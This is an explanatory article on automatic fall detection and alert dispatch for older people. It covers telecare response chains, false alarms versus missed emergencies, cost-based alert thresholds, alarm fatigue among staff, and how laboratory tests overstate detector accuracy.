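# Automatic alerts and dispatch in eldercare: handling false alarms and missed emergencies

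## What these systems are and how an alert becomes a visit

Automatic alert systems for older people combine sensors, software and a response service. The sensors may be on a wrist, on a front door or in a care-home bedroom, and some services use a daily phone call instead. When the readings suggest that a person may need help, the software sends an alert, and somebody has to act on it. Much of this work is telecare, in which a service monitors alarms and sensors in a person's home from a distance and can send help. Staff at an alarm receiving centre take the alerts, speak to the person and decide whom to send.

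The *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025), from the UK government's health and technology departments (DHSC and DSIT), estimates that two million people in the UK use telecare. The *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement* (2026), from the UK's fire chiefs (NFCC), estimates that about 500,000 of them live in care homes, supported housing or sheltered schemes. The country has roughly 163 alarm receiving centres, and one large supplier handles 4 million calls a year. The most common device is still a pendant with a button. Fewer than a tenth of services use software designed to predict problems.

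### One fall, six links

*智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (冀, 2026), a report for Chinese state media, describes a very old person living alone in the Gulou district of Nanjing who fell in the bathroom and could not stand up. Six things had to go right before a helper arrived.

1. The device is present and working. A radar unit covered the bathroom and had power. The resident did not have to wear or remember anything.
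2. The software detects the event. The unit tracks a body as a moving cloud of points, without taking pictures, and the software classed this track as abnormal.
3. The signal arrives. The alert went to the neighbourhood's eldercare platform and from there to the phone of a social worker, Pan Yan.
4. Someone or something verifies the alert. Verification means checking it by voice, image or a second signal before help sets out. The report mentions no such step in Nanjing, where the visit itself seems to have served as the check.
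5. Someone sends help. Here the people who received the alert were also the people who went.
6. Help arrives in time. Pan's team reached the flat within minutes.

Help needs to arrive quickly because a person who falls may be unable to get up. Remaining on the floor this way, usually for an hour or more, is called a long lie. It can lead to pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia, even when the fall broke no bones.

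A chain like this is less reliable than any of its links. If each of the six links worked 95% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 74% of the time. Real failures are not independent (a power cut can disable a sensor and a phone line together), so this calculation only illustrates why a service shouldn't be judged by its detector alone. The Nanjing case is also a success story that the neighbourhood chose to share. The neighbourhood had fitted radar for 87 residents and reported three rescues, but it gave no figures for false alarms or for falls that the radar missed.

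### Four families of system

Wearable fall detectors are the most familiar. *How Fall Detection Works*, from the American alarm company Lifeline, describes a help button containing an accelerometer, which measures sudden changes in speed, and a barometric sensor, which measures the slight change in air pressure as the button drops towards the floor. If the software detects a jolt, a loss of height and, in most designs, a short stillness afterwards, the button calls a response centre without being pressed. An operator then asks through the device whether the person is all right. Lifeline concedes that the device may miss a slow slide to the floor or a fall cushioned by furniture. Centre for Care's *On hold* (2025) explains that many home alarms in Britain still use the old analogue telephone network. The device sends a tone down the line to an operator, who then tries to speak to the person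 through a unit in the home.

Home activity sensors track everyday actions such as opening a door or using water. In Hefei, in eastern China, a contact on the front door triggers a lower-level alert after 24 hours without an opening and a higher-level one after 48. Both alerts go to the resident's children and to community workers. The city now monitors more than 13,100 older people. In one of its districts, with over 600 homes, officials deal with about a dozen alerts a day, according to People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). Putuo, a district of Shanghai, puts the sensor on the water meter instead. If a household uses less than 0.01 cubic metres (ten litres) in a day, the service phones the resident, and if nobody answers, it asks relatives and the neighbourhood committee to go and look. Other products use routine-deviation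 detection, which learns what is normal for one household instead of applying a fixed limit. The UK government announcement *4D tech to prevent falls to be rolled out* describes one that learns a person's routine from the home's electricity use and alerts carers to departures from it.

Care homes use cameras, radar and microphones, mostly in bedrooms and at night, and the alerts go to staff already in the building. NHS England has described a pilot of an acoustic monitor that filters out background noise, builds a profile of the sounds a resident usually makes, and alerts staff to sounds that are abnormal for that resident, such as a call for help. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* reports a similar pilot in Dorset, where the alerts appeared on staff's handheld devices. The London trials in Health Innovation Network's *Exploring the use of technology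 to detect and prevent falls* (2025) also included a battery-powered 3D sensor, a hub that registers door openings, light use and bathroom visits, and an acoustic system with an optional camera. The camera can run in a privacy mode or in full view, depending on what the resident has agreed to. Similar systems are also used in private homes, as the Nanjing radar was.

Automated check-in calls detect only whether a person picks up the phone and perhaps presses a key. Wake County Sheriff's Office's *Well Check Program*, in North Carolina, calls residents who live alone at 9:00 and, if they don't answer, again at 9:05 and 9:10. If the third call goes unanswered, it calls a contact the resident has named, and if nobody has heard from the resident, a deputy goes to the house. Passing on an unresolved alert after a set time is called escalation. A similar scheme in Delaware, which WHYY's *‘I’ll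 be with you for the rest of my life’* describes, led a daughter to her 99-year-old mother, who had fallen that morning and could not get up to call for help. Newer versions hold a conversation. The South Korean system in ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) asks about sleep, medicines and health, and alerts a social worker when an answer is unusual.

Check-in calls come only once a day, so someone who falls at ten, after the morning call, may lie there until the next one. The Delaware programme found one man after 19 hours on the floor of a hot garage. The advantage of check-in calls over pendants is that an unanswered call counts as an alert, so even a broken telephone leads to a visit. With a pendant, silence is taken to mean that all is well, so one with a dead battery looks the same as one worn by a healthy person.

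### Why buttons were not enough

A button helps only a person who is conscious, has it within reach and is willing to press it. Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) argue for automatic detectors in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, noting that about half of older people who fall cannot get up unaided, even when they have no injury. A study in Cambridge measured how often people who cannot get up after a fall press the button.

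Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 for a year or until death. The participants were survivors of a much larger group recruited through general practices in the 1980s, so they were a fair sample of very old people in the city, not only those known to a falls clinic. They or their carers reported falls weekly by post, or by telephone. A nurse called or visited after each fall to ask whether the person had been able to get up, how long they had been on the floor and whether they had called for help.

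Sixty-six people fell a total of 265 times. In 143 of those falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. They had some form of call alarm in 141 of the 143 but did not use it in 113 (80%). In 38 of the 141 falls, the person was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those 38 they had not used the alarm.

The 80% is a share of falls, so people who fell often count for more in it. Aziz and colleagues wrongly cite it as a share of older adults. It also combines pendants with fixed bells. Of the 141 falls, 66 happened in care homes and hospitals, where the alarm was typically a bell in the room, and 62 of those led to no call. In private homes and sheltered flats, 51 of 75 falls (68%) led to no call.

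One or possibly two of the 28 falls in which the person used the alarm ended in a long lie, compared with about a third of the 113 in which they did not. But the people who used it were likely to be less cognitively impaired, and severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie. It multiplied the odds by about eight, with a wide margin of two to 31 because the sample was small. Some of the difference must therefore come from who used the alarm. Long lies are also more common among people over 90. In Cambridge, 30% of those who fell had at least one, compared with 16% in an earlier British survey of people over 65 who had fallen at home.

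The reasons people gave for not raising the alarm are as useful as the counts, because an automatic trigger addresses only some of them. It would help the confused woman who wrongly believed she had set off her alarm. An automatic pendant would not help the person who hung theirs on the back of a chair, or the one who left it on the bedside table at night and lay on the floor until someone came by with a newspaper the next morning, though radar on the wall would. Other people had the button within reach and chose not to press it. One woman left hers alone "for fear of being taken into hospital", and an automatic alert would have overridden her choice. Fleming and Brayne suggested only that automatic detectors could shorten the time people with cognitive impairment spend on the floor, and their study did not test one.

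### Two errors, anywhere in the chain

A false alarm is an alert with no emergency behind it. A missed emergency is one that produced no alert, or whose alert somebody dismissed or nobody answered. Either can occur at any of the six links, so a better detector alone won't prevent them all.

Emergencies can be missed in several ways. One man in the Cambridge study pressed his pendant after a fall and got no response because of a power cut the day before. Software may never recognise a slow slide as a fall. An alert can also fail to reach the monitoring centre. In Housing LIN's *TAPPI Days*, the managing director of Appello, a telecare company, says that an average of 20% of calls from analogue telecare equipment failed to connect in 2024. Appello has an interest in replacing that equipment, so the figure deserves some caution. More importantly, the monitoring centre cannot see such a failure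 until afterwards. A fault that stops alerts without anyone noticing is called a silent failure. DHSC and DSIT confirm a small number of deaths in cases where telecare did not work properly after a move to a digital phone line.

Even when an alert arrives, help may not come in time. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that in a South Australian trial of cameras and microphones, a staff member worn down by false alerts did not respond to a resident's real fall, a problem usually called alert fatigue. NFCC, drawing on coroners' reports into fire deaths, lists operators who closed an alarm too early and operators who failed to pass on a building's access code, without which a crew may reach the right address but get inside too late.

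False alarms also have many causes. People can pull an alarm cord by mistake, and the daughter of one Cambridge participant said her mother often went without the kitchen or bathroom light for fear of doing so. A heavy landing in a chair can resemble a fall, and unstable power or internet connections can set off alarms. Verification should stop most of these false alarms but often does not. In the year to March 2025, 39,719 false fire alarms from equipment in dwellings came from alarm receiving centres, and NFCC blames poor call handling and filtering for many such calls. Where the rule is to send someone when a person doesn't respond, a missed phone call can lead to a visit. The Delaware police make eight to ten of these visits a month and usually find the person fine. Even a visit may not show whether the person is safe. In June 2026, community workers in Hefei went to the home of a woman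 whose door had not opened for 48 hours, and learned only from her relatives that she was already in hospital.

The errors also make each other more likely, and not only through alert fatigue. NFCC warns that while a centre is handling a false signal from a home, it cannot communicate with the resident, so a real emergency there would not get through.

### Who decides to send help

Systems differ in how much they leave to people after the alert goes out. The simplest only send a message, for example to a daughter's phone, and verification and everything after it depend on whether she sees the message, understands it and can get there. Lancashire County Council is moving partly in this direction by encouraging people to use their own phones and speakers so that family or friends can do the monitoring. The council expects this to save money, but it also means there may be nobody on duty overnight.

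Other systems notify a person who decides how to respond. These include alarm receiving centres and Lifeline's response centre, where the operator may ring a neighbour, a relative or an ambulance. Check-in calls fall in between, because a fixed sequence of steps sets much of the response in advance. In Wake County, the sequence ends with a deputy at the house. Maryland's state-run service, described in the Department of Aging's *Senior Call Check and Social Connections*, ends by notifying the local non-emergency service, and the department states that it will not call 911.

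A few systems call an emergency service directly. According to Apple, its watch responds to a hard fall by tapping the wrist, sounding an alarm and showing a message that the wearer can dismiss. If the wearer stays immobile for about a minute, a 30-second countdown starts, with a sound that grows louder. When the countdown ends, the watch calls the emergency number if it has a connection, plays a recorded message and gives the location as coordinates. Until a dispatcher answers, no one else is involved, and the only checks are the wearer's stillness and the unanswered countdown.

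If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for a response and does not call on its own. This prevents many calls to the dispatcher about people who have tripped and got up again. However, the watch also doesn't call for someone who can move but cannot get up, unless they use the slider on the screen. One care-home resident in the Cambridge study spent over an hour crawling around her bed to reach the call bell.

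## Choosing what triggers an alert and where to set the threshold

An alert service must decide which events count as emergencies. It could want an alert after every fall, only after falls from which the person does not get up, or only when a watch detects that its wearer is lying still. This choice affects the number of false alarms even if the detector is perfect. In the Cambridge study of people over 90, a perfect fall detector would have raised 265 alerts. In 122 of those falls, the person could get up or had somebody with them. If only the other 143 count as emergencies, nearly half of the alerts would have been false alarms.

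Designers can narrow a trigger by requiring several signs together. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, compared their software with an older rule that requires three: a dip in acceleration as the body drops, a peak above 2 g (twice the pull of gravity), and a lying posture about two seconds later. Few everyday movements meet all three, so the rule avoids many false alarms, but it misses people who end up slumped against a wall. A rule that accepted any one of the signs would catch those people but would also cause many more false alarms.

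Many detectors turn the evidence into a score and raise an alert when it reaches a threshold. Soft falls and heavy landings in a chair produce overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. A lower threshold catches more soft falls but causes more false alarms when people sit down heavily, and a higher one does the opposite. Only better sensors or software can reduce missed falls and false alarms at the same time.

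### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that turn out to be real emergencies is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alarms)

As an example of how low it can be, suppose 1,000 people wear a detector, each falls once a year, and every fall counts as an emergency. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, and each person sets off one false alarm every 20 days.

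- The detector catches 800 of the 1,000 falls and misses 200.
- False alarms come to 1,000 × 365 ÷ 20 = 18,250 a year.
- The PPV is 800 ÷ (800 + 18,250), or about 4%.

Staff would get about 52 alerts a day, two of them real. The detector is decent, giving each wearer a false alarm only one day in 20. But a wearer falls about once a year and sits down, bends over and bumps into things every day, so even a small error rate on ordinary movements produces far more false alarms than real ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that this happens even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds.

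For half the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to drop 23-fold to 800 a year, or from one per person every 20 days to one every 456 days. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 1,000 falls would have a PPV of only about 5%. The assumed rate of one false alarm every 20 days is already optimistic, since the detector that Palmerini and colleagues built produced 0.56 an hour.

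The PPV also depends on who wears the device. The Cambridge participants fell about 2.4 times a year each. A thousand people like them would produce about 1,900 true alerts alongside the same 18,250 false alarms, for a PPV of just under 10%. For a thousand fitter people who each fell once in five years, the PPV would be below 1%. A supplier's figure from a nursing home is therefore a poor guide to how the same device will perform among healthy 70-year-olds.

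### A threshold based on costs

A low PPV does not by itself make a service wasteful, because the two errors differ in cost. Let C_F be the cost of a needless visit, C_M the cost of a missed emergency, and p the probability that a particular alert is real. Sending help carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, for the chance that the visit is needless. Not sending carries an expected cost of p × C_M. Sending is the cheaper choice when

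p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for sending someone is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. In the illustrative service, visiting after every alert would lead to 18,250 needless visits. Ignoring every alert would miss 800 emergencies, which is as bad as 800 × 99 = 79,200 needless visits. On these numbers the service should send someone after every alert, even though 96 visits in 100 would find no emergency.

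The 4% is an average, but the rule applies to each alert separately. A hard impact followed by stillness might have a 30% chance of being real, and a light bump a 0.2% chance. The service should respond to the first and drop the second. To do this, it needs to know the probability that each alert is real, and a detector's score often isn't a true probability. Palmerini and colleagues' software raises an alert at a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They discarded 90% of the ordinary movements from its training data so that these would not vastly outnumber the falls. As a result, a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a fall in daily life. A service has to work out the probability for each score from its own records of which alerts proved real.

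Anyone who sets an alert threshold is judging, knowingly or not, how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) makes this point about weather forecasters, who assume how much harm false alarms and missed events do to the public whenever they issue a plain warning instead of a probability. In eldercare, a service that sends help only when an alert is more likely real than not is treating a missed fall as no worse than a wasted trip. Few commissioners would agree to that if a supplier asked them directly, so it is worth asking how many wasted trips a product's default setting treats as equal to one missed emergency.

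### False alarms raise their own cost

The rule treats C_F as a constant, but in practice it grows with the number of false alarms, partly because responders can only be in one place at a time. Suppose each of the 52 daily alerts in the illustrative service takes a responder 45 minutes, and two responders are on duty around the clock. Visits would fill about 39 of their combined 48 hours a day. If alerts came in at random, a person with a real emergency would probably find both responders already out. C_F then includes the extra time somebody else spends on the floor because of one more needless visit.

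False alarms also change how people behave, as Roulston and Smith illustrate with the fable of the shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming long before that.

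To find the best warning threshold, Roulston and Smith modeled people who act on a smaller share of warnings as the threshold drops. They kept the cost ratio at the equivalent of 1 to 99. For users only mildly put off by false alarms, the best threshold rose from 1% to about 30%, and the expected cost fell by more than half. In their formula, such users act on about 40% of warnings when the threshold is 1% and about 79% when it is 30%.

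That result assumes that confident warnings are about as common as doubtful ones. When the event is rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because the confident warnings that people would trust hardly ever come. Falls are rare, so an eldercare service probably can't fix its problem by raising the threshold alone. Roulston and Smith also had no measurements of how quickly false alarms make people stop responding, which they describe as poorly understood, though psychologists have studied it in the laboratory.

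### How people respond to unreliable alarms

After many false alarms, people tend to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

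Probability matching, in which staff answer the same share of alerts as they expect to be real, gives poor results when they cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30 of 100 alerts are real and staff pick 30 to answer, on average they will reach nine of the real emergencies, make 21 needless visits and leave 21 people without help.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with a total of 256 people. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they did sums to order supplies while an alarm flagged faulty containers. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The groups differed only in the number of faulty containers, which varied the PPV (the share of alarms that were correct) from 10% to 90%. The students practised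 with feedback and then learned the alarm's true record.

By the second round, students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% were answering about 16% of them, while students whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90% were answering almost all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

These response rates do not transfer directly to care staff. The students lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so their threshold under the cost rule was 50%. Those who ignored an alarm with a PPV of 10% were therefore making the better choice for their score. A care worker who ignores an alert knows that someone may be lying on the floor. Like the students, though, care staff probably learn how reliable an alarm is and adjust to it.

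The other three experiments let students check an alarm before acting on it. When a check took about eight seconds, the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked almost all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. The checks took time, though, and students with a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task had a larger effect. Three of the 12 students who then had a PPV of 10% ignored more than nine alarms in ten, although they could have checked them. A quick check seems to protect against the cry-wolf effect only when staff have time to make it.

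Unreliable alarms also slow people down. Manzey and colleagues report that in Getty's experiments people mostly responded quickly when the PPV was 39% or more, and slowly when it was 25%. Even one false alarm can have this effect if it comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026), Weibull, Norell and colleagues put 80 drivers in a simulator that warned them of an ambulance or police car coming up behind. Drivers whose first warning was false held up the next real emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first warning was true. By the next true warning the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, so the effect of one false warning faded after drivers had received a true one.

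Results on how many false alarms people will tolerate are mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, played beeps to drivers who were watching dashcam clips for hazards. Drivers responded faster when the beeps sometimes failed to sound but never sounded falsely. In a second experiment with 48 other drivers, some beeps were false, and the benefit disappeared even when the beeps were right on 80% of clips. However, the drivers were already finding about 93% of the hazards, which left little room for improvement. Earlier simulator studies had also found faster braking despite frequent false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance, and they considered systems that miss events worse than those that give false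 alarms. The illustrative fall service has 91 false alarms for every miss, so their result is weak evidence that people would tolerate its false alarms.

Evidence from hospitals is closer to eldercare. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that looked at alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored alarms, and others switched them off. The unanswered fall in the South Australian care-home trial fits this pattern. The pattern may not hold equally for families, because a daughter who gets 18 false alarms a year is in a very different position from a student who gets several a minute.

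### How losses add up along the chain

An alert that nobody answers leaves the person in the same position as a fall that the software never detected. A service can compare the two losses by giving each link in the chain its own success rate. Here is an illustrative set for people who fall and need help:

| Link | Success rate | People still on course for help, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person is wearing a working device | 0.80 | 800 |
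| The software detects the fall | 0.80 | 640 |
| The signal arrives | 0.98 | 627 |
| Someone accepts the alert and sends help | 0.95 | 596 |
| Help arrives in time | 0.95 | 566 |

The product, 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, is about 0.57. A service with an "80% sensitive" detector would fail 434 people in 1,000, and the largest group, 200 people, would not be wearing a working device. Increasing the share of people who wear one would help exactly as much as the same improvement in the software. The multiplication is exact even if the links are not independent, as long as each rate is calculated only from the emergencies that got through the previous link.

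Suppliers tend to quote results for one link in the chain. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *An Edge-Cloud Collaborative Architecture for Proactive Elderly Care*, report that their home-monitoring system delivered 98.5% of its alerts, in under three seconds. That is a good result for the third row of the table, but it doesn't cover the other four rows.

The table also shows how a more sensitive setting can backfire. Suppose the service lowers its threshold and detection rises from 80% to 90%, but the extra false alarms wear staff down until they act on 70% of real alerts instead of 95%. The overall figure drops from 57% to 47%. With these numbers, the lower threshold helps only if staff still act on more than about 84% of real alerts. A supplier can measure the gain in sensitivity on a test bench but not the loss in response, which appears only after the system has been running for a while.

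### Fixed, personal and graded thresholds

A fixed threshold sets the same limit for everyone, such as Putuo's minimum of ten litres of water a day. It is easy to explain, and an investigator can check afterwards whether an alert should have gone out. However, it does not account for differences between people and homes. A leaking toilet could use ten litres a day and prevent an alert when the resident collapses, while a resident who goes away for a weekend will trigger a false alert.

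Wearers differ greatly in how often they make movements that a device could mistake for a fall. Palmerini and colleagues recorded 15 people for 12 hours each and counted the movements strong enough that the software had to classify them. The count ranged from three for one person to 8,503 for another, who accounted for about 41% of the total. The software mistook about one in 200 of these movements for a fall. At that rate, if every day were like the recorded one, the person with the lowest count would have a false alarm about every two months, and the person with the highest would have more than 40 a day. A fixed threshold therefore gives a few wearers most of the false alarms, and those wearers have the most reason to take the device off.

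A service can set a different threshold for each person. It can raise the threshold for someone who sets off many false alarms, though it will then miss more of that person's softer falls. It can also lower the threshold for someone who could not get up alone, because a missed fall would be more dangerous for them.

A service learns about false alarms much faster than it learns about missed falls. A wearer may produce dozens of false alarms in a few months but very few falls. The 40 people whose falls Palmerini and colleagues analysed had a median of two each, far too few to show how changing the threshold affects the device's sensitivity for one person. Staff who tune a device after each complaint will see fewer false alarms but have no sign that misses are increasing. A sensible safeguard is to limit how far anyone can raise an individual's threshold and to measure misses across all wearers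 with similar settings.

Personal settings are hardest to get right for people with dementia, who may need them most. Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2025), who are developing floor-vibration sensors for people with dementia, point out in *RARR* that behaviour varies more from day to day in people with cognitive impairment. A threshold tight enough to catch a real change will therefore trigger alerts on many ordinary days. One person's settings can also fit another person poorly. After the researchers tuned their software on one volunteer, it recognised that person's activities 71% of the time, and its accuracy for three others ranged from 50% to 75%.

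Graded thresholds split alerts into levels, as Hefei's door sensors do with their two time limits. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested grading by probability with 44 students in the same simulated chemical plant (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). Every version of the alarm raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and only the labels on the alerts differed.

| Version | Level | Share real | Alerts answered |
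| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Amber warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Yellow warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer needless repairs but did not miss significantly fewer faults. The table suggests that this is because they missed most of the faults that set off only warnings. About 29 of the 68 alerts were real. Students with graded alerts caught all 14 or so of the real faults that set off alarms, but only three or four of the roughly 15 that set off warnings, about 18 in total. Students with the single-level alarm would have caught about 16 if they had chosen at random which alerts to answer.

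With three alert levels, the students largely ignored the yellow alerts and answered most of the amber and red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students were treating the system as a single alarm with a higher threshold. If so, a service could get much of the benefit by raising the threshold and skipping the colours. The experiment couldn't show whether this is true because it had no single-level alarm with the higher threshold.

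The students could only repair the container or leave it. A care service has cheaper responses than a visit, so grading its alerts could reduce misses as well as false alarms. If a needless phone call costs a twentieth as much as a needless visit, the cost rule justifies a call when the probability of an emergency is about 0.05%, provided that an unanswered call leads to a visit. Zhou and Wang's design partly follows this approach by notifying family first, then community doctors and then nearby volunteers as the estimated risk rises. They tested how well it recognises activities and anomalies on public datasets, which cannot show whether a relative would act on a low-level alert. About half of the real faults in the students' experiment were among the warnings, so a service that adds a lower alert level without making anyone responsible for it may leave many real emergencies unattended.

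## Testing a fall detector before relying on it

A service needs the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate to apply the cost rule or to estimate how many people its chain will fail. Suppliers can usually provide both figures, but the figures tend to come from laboratory tests in which healthy volunteers fall onto mats. Palmerini and colleagues cite one wearable detector whose manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 94%, based on staged falls by 59 people. When 18 older people used it in daily life, it detected 25% of their falls.

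### How a worn detector recognises a fall

An accelerometer lying on a table reads 1 g because it measures the table's push against gravity. In free fall nothing supports the device, so the reading drops towards zero. Most detectors combine the readings along three axes into a single magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which doesn't depend on the device's orientation.

Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, tested 13 published sets of rules for turning this signal into an alert. Bourke and colleagues designed the set that best balanced detecting falls against raising false alarms. It uses a sensor at the waist and works as follows.

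1. The body drops. The magnitude falls below 0.65 g as the person loses support.
2. The body hits something. The magnitude rises above 2.8 g within 0.6 seconds of the drop. The software also adds up the acceleration on the way down to estimate the downward speed, which must exceed 0.7 metres per second.
3. The person is lying down. The direction of gravity gives the tilt of the sensor. Between one and three seconds after the impact, the waist must be more than 60 degrees from upright for over three quarters of the time.

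Many products add stillness as a fourth condition, as Apple's watch does before it starts its countdown.

Checking posture removes many false alarms because the trunk of someone who sits down hard stays upright. Bagalà and colleagues tested detection rules on a day's recording from each of three patients. Two rules that used a single acceleration threshold gave more than 60 false alarms per person on average, while a rule that also checked posture gave 20.

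A trained classifier replaces the list of conditions with a boundary that software works out from examples. Palmerini and colleagues started from recordings in which experts had marked the real falls. Whenever the magnitude peaked above 1.4 g, their software cut out the 26.5 seconds around the peak and reduced them to five numbers:

- the lowest reading just before the peak
- the height of the peak
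- how closely the jolt resembled an average fall
- how regular the movement was just afterwards, since a walking rhythm suggests that the person is on their feet
- how much the person moved over the next 24.5 seconds

The classifier learned which combinations of these numbers go with a fall from examples of real falls and thousands of ordinary movements. A strong sign can make up for a weak one, so the classifier may still count a soft landing as a fall if the person hardly moves afterward. Fixed rules would exclude any landing below the impact threshold.

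The researchers tested the classifier only on people whose recordings they had left out of the training. It caught 81% of the falls and gave 0.56 false alarms an hour, while the older three-part rule caught 30% of the same falls and gave 0.82 false alarms an hour. The classifier may have done better partly because it had learned from falls in the same collection, recorded with the same kinds of sensor.

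### Radar and cameras

*Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* explains that radar fall detectors send out radio waves about 5 millimetres long and time the reflections. A trained classifier sorts the changing reflections into falls and other movements. Depth cameras use near-infrared light in a similar way, so they also work in the dark. The software in one such camera estimates the positions of 18 points on the body, joins them into a stick figure and raises an alert when the figure moves like a falling person.

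Radar units and cameras cover only the space in front of them, so a service has to count falls in the corridor or garden as misses if no other device covers those areas.

### Why laboratory scores mislead

Testing a fall detector is difficult even in a careful laboratory study. *Preliminary Examination of the Accuracy of a Fall Detection Device* (2020) compared fall detection by Starkey's hearing aids and a Lifeline pendant. Starkey paid for the study, which researchers in Canada carried out. Ten adults aged 20 to 32 watched videos of real falls in care homes and imitated them on a padded platform, wearing helmets. The researchers tripped them with an ankle tether or moved the platform under their feet. If a volunteer stayed upright, the researchers changed the instruction to "Avoid trying to recover balance." After landing, volunteers had to stay down for 35 seconds, because walking within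 30 seconds of a fall can cancel the pendant's alert.

The pendant detected 198 of the 240 falls (82.5%). It gave no false alarms during 240 everyday movements such as sitting down, picking up a pen and climbing stairs.

Unlike people staging a fall, older people in daily life don't expect to fall, and they try to save themselves by grabbing at furniture or taking a quick step. Aziz and colleagues suggest that these attempts partly explain why the signals from real falls vary much more than those from staged ones. Of the 32 real falls that Bagalà and colleagues collected, nine ended on a bed or sofa, or involved hitting a wall, a locker or a desk. People who fall in daily life also don't deliberately lie still for 35 seconds to help the software detect the fall.

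The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included only 240 movements. A detector that mistook one movement in 200 for a fall, roughly the error rate of Palmerini and colleagues' classifier, would have a 30% chance of raising no false alarms in 240 movements.

Short recordings have the same weakness. Aziz and colleagues recorded five young adults going about their normal lives for a total of 28.6 hours and got no false alarms. Among care-home residents, the same software produced 0.05 false alarms an hour, or more than one a day. At that rate, about a quarter of 28.6-hour recordings would contain none.

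### Thirteen algorithms on 29 real falls

Bagalà and colleagues were the first to run a range of published algorithms on the same set of real falls. They had usable recordings of 29 falls, nearly all by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. On average, the 13 algorithms detected 57% of these falls, compared with 91% in their designers' own tests.

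The algorithms missed some falls because the landing was too soft. Falls onto beds and sofas or against walls often did not reach the impact threshold, which the designers had set using staged falls onto mats. The algorithms missed other falls because the person never lay flat, but landed on their buttocks or knees or ended up against a table or a walking frame. In general, the more conditions an algorithm imposed, the more falls it missed.

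When the researchers loosened the thresholds of two of the simplest rules enough to catch all 29 falls, the rules gave between 22 and 85 false alarms per person per day. Eight stricter rules, all from one research group, gave fewer than nine a day but caught less than 55% of the falls. Bourke and colleagues' algorithm caught 24 of the 29 falls (83%) with about five false alarms a day, whereas its designers had reported that it caught 100% with 0.6 a day.

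This was a small test on people with an unusual disease, and the daily false alarms come from only three of them. Still, every algorithm had the same falls to detect, so differences between patients cannot explain why some algorithms did much worse than others.

### Tests on older people in daily life

Several groups have since tested detectors on older people over longer periods. Kangas, Korpelainen and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, monitored 16 people in elderly care units for a total of 15,500 hours. Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, gave an experimental pendant to 62 residents of a Boston nursing home for six months. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, put depth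 cameras on the ceilings of residents' rooms in a Tokyo care home for people with Parkinson's and related diseases.

| Test | Device and people | Falls caught | False alarms per person in 24 hours of monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kangas and colleagues | Worn sensor, 16 people in care units | 12 of 15 (80%) | 1.2 |
| Lipsitz and colleagues | Pendant, 62 nursing-home residents | 17 of 89 (19%) | 0.01 |
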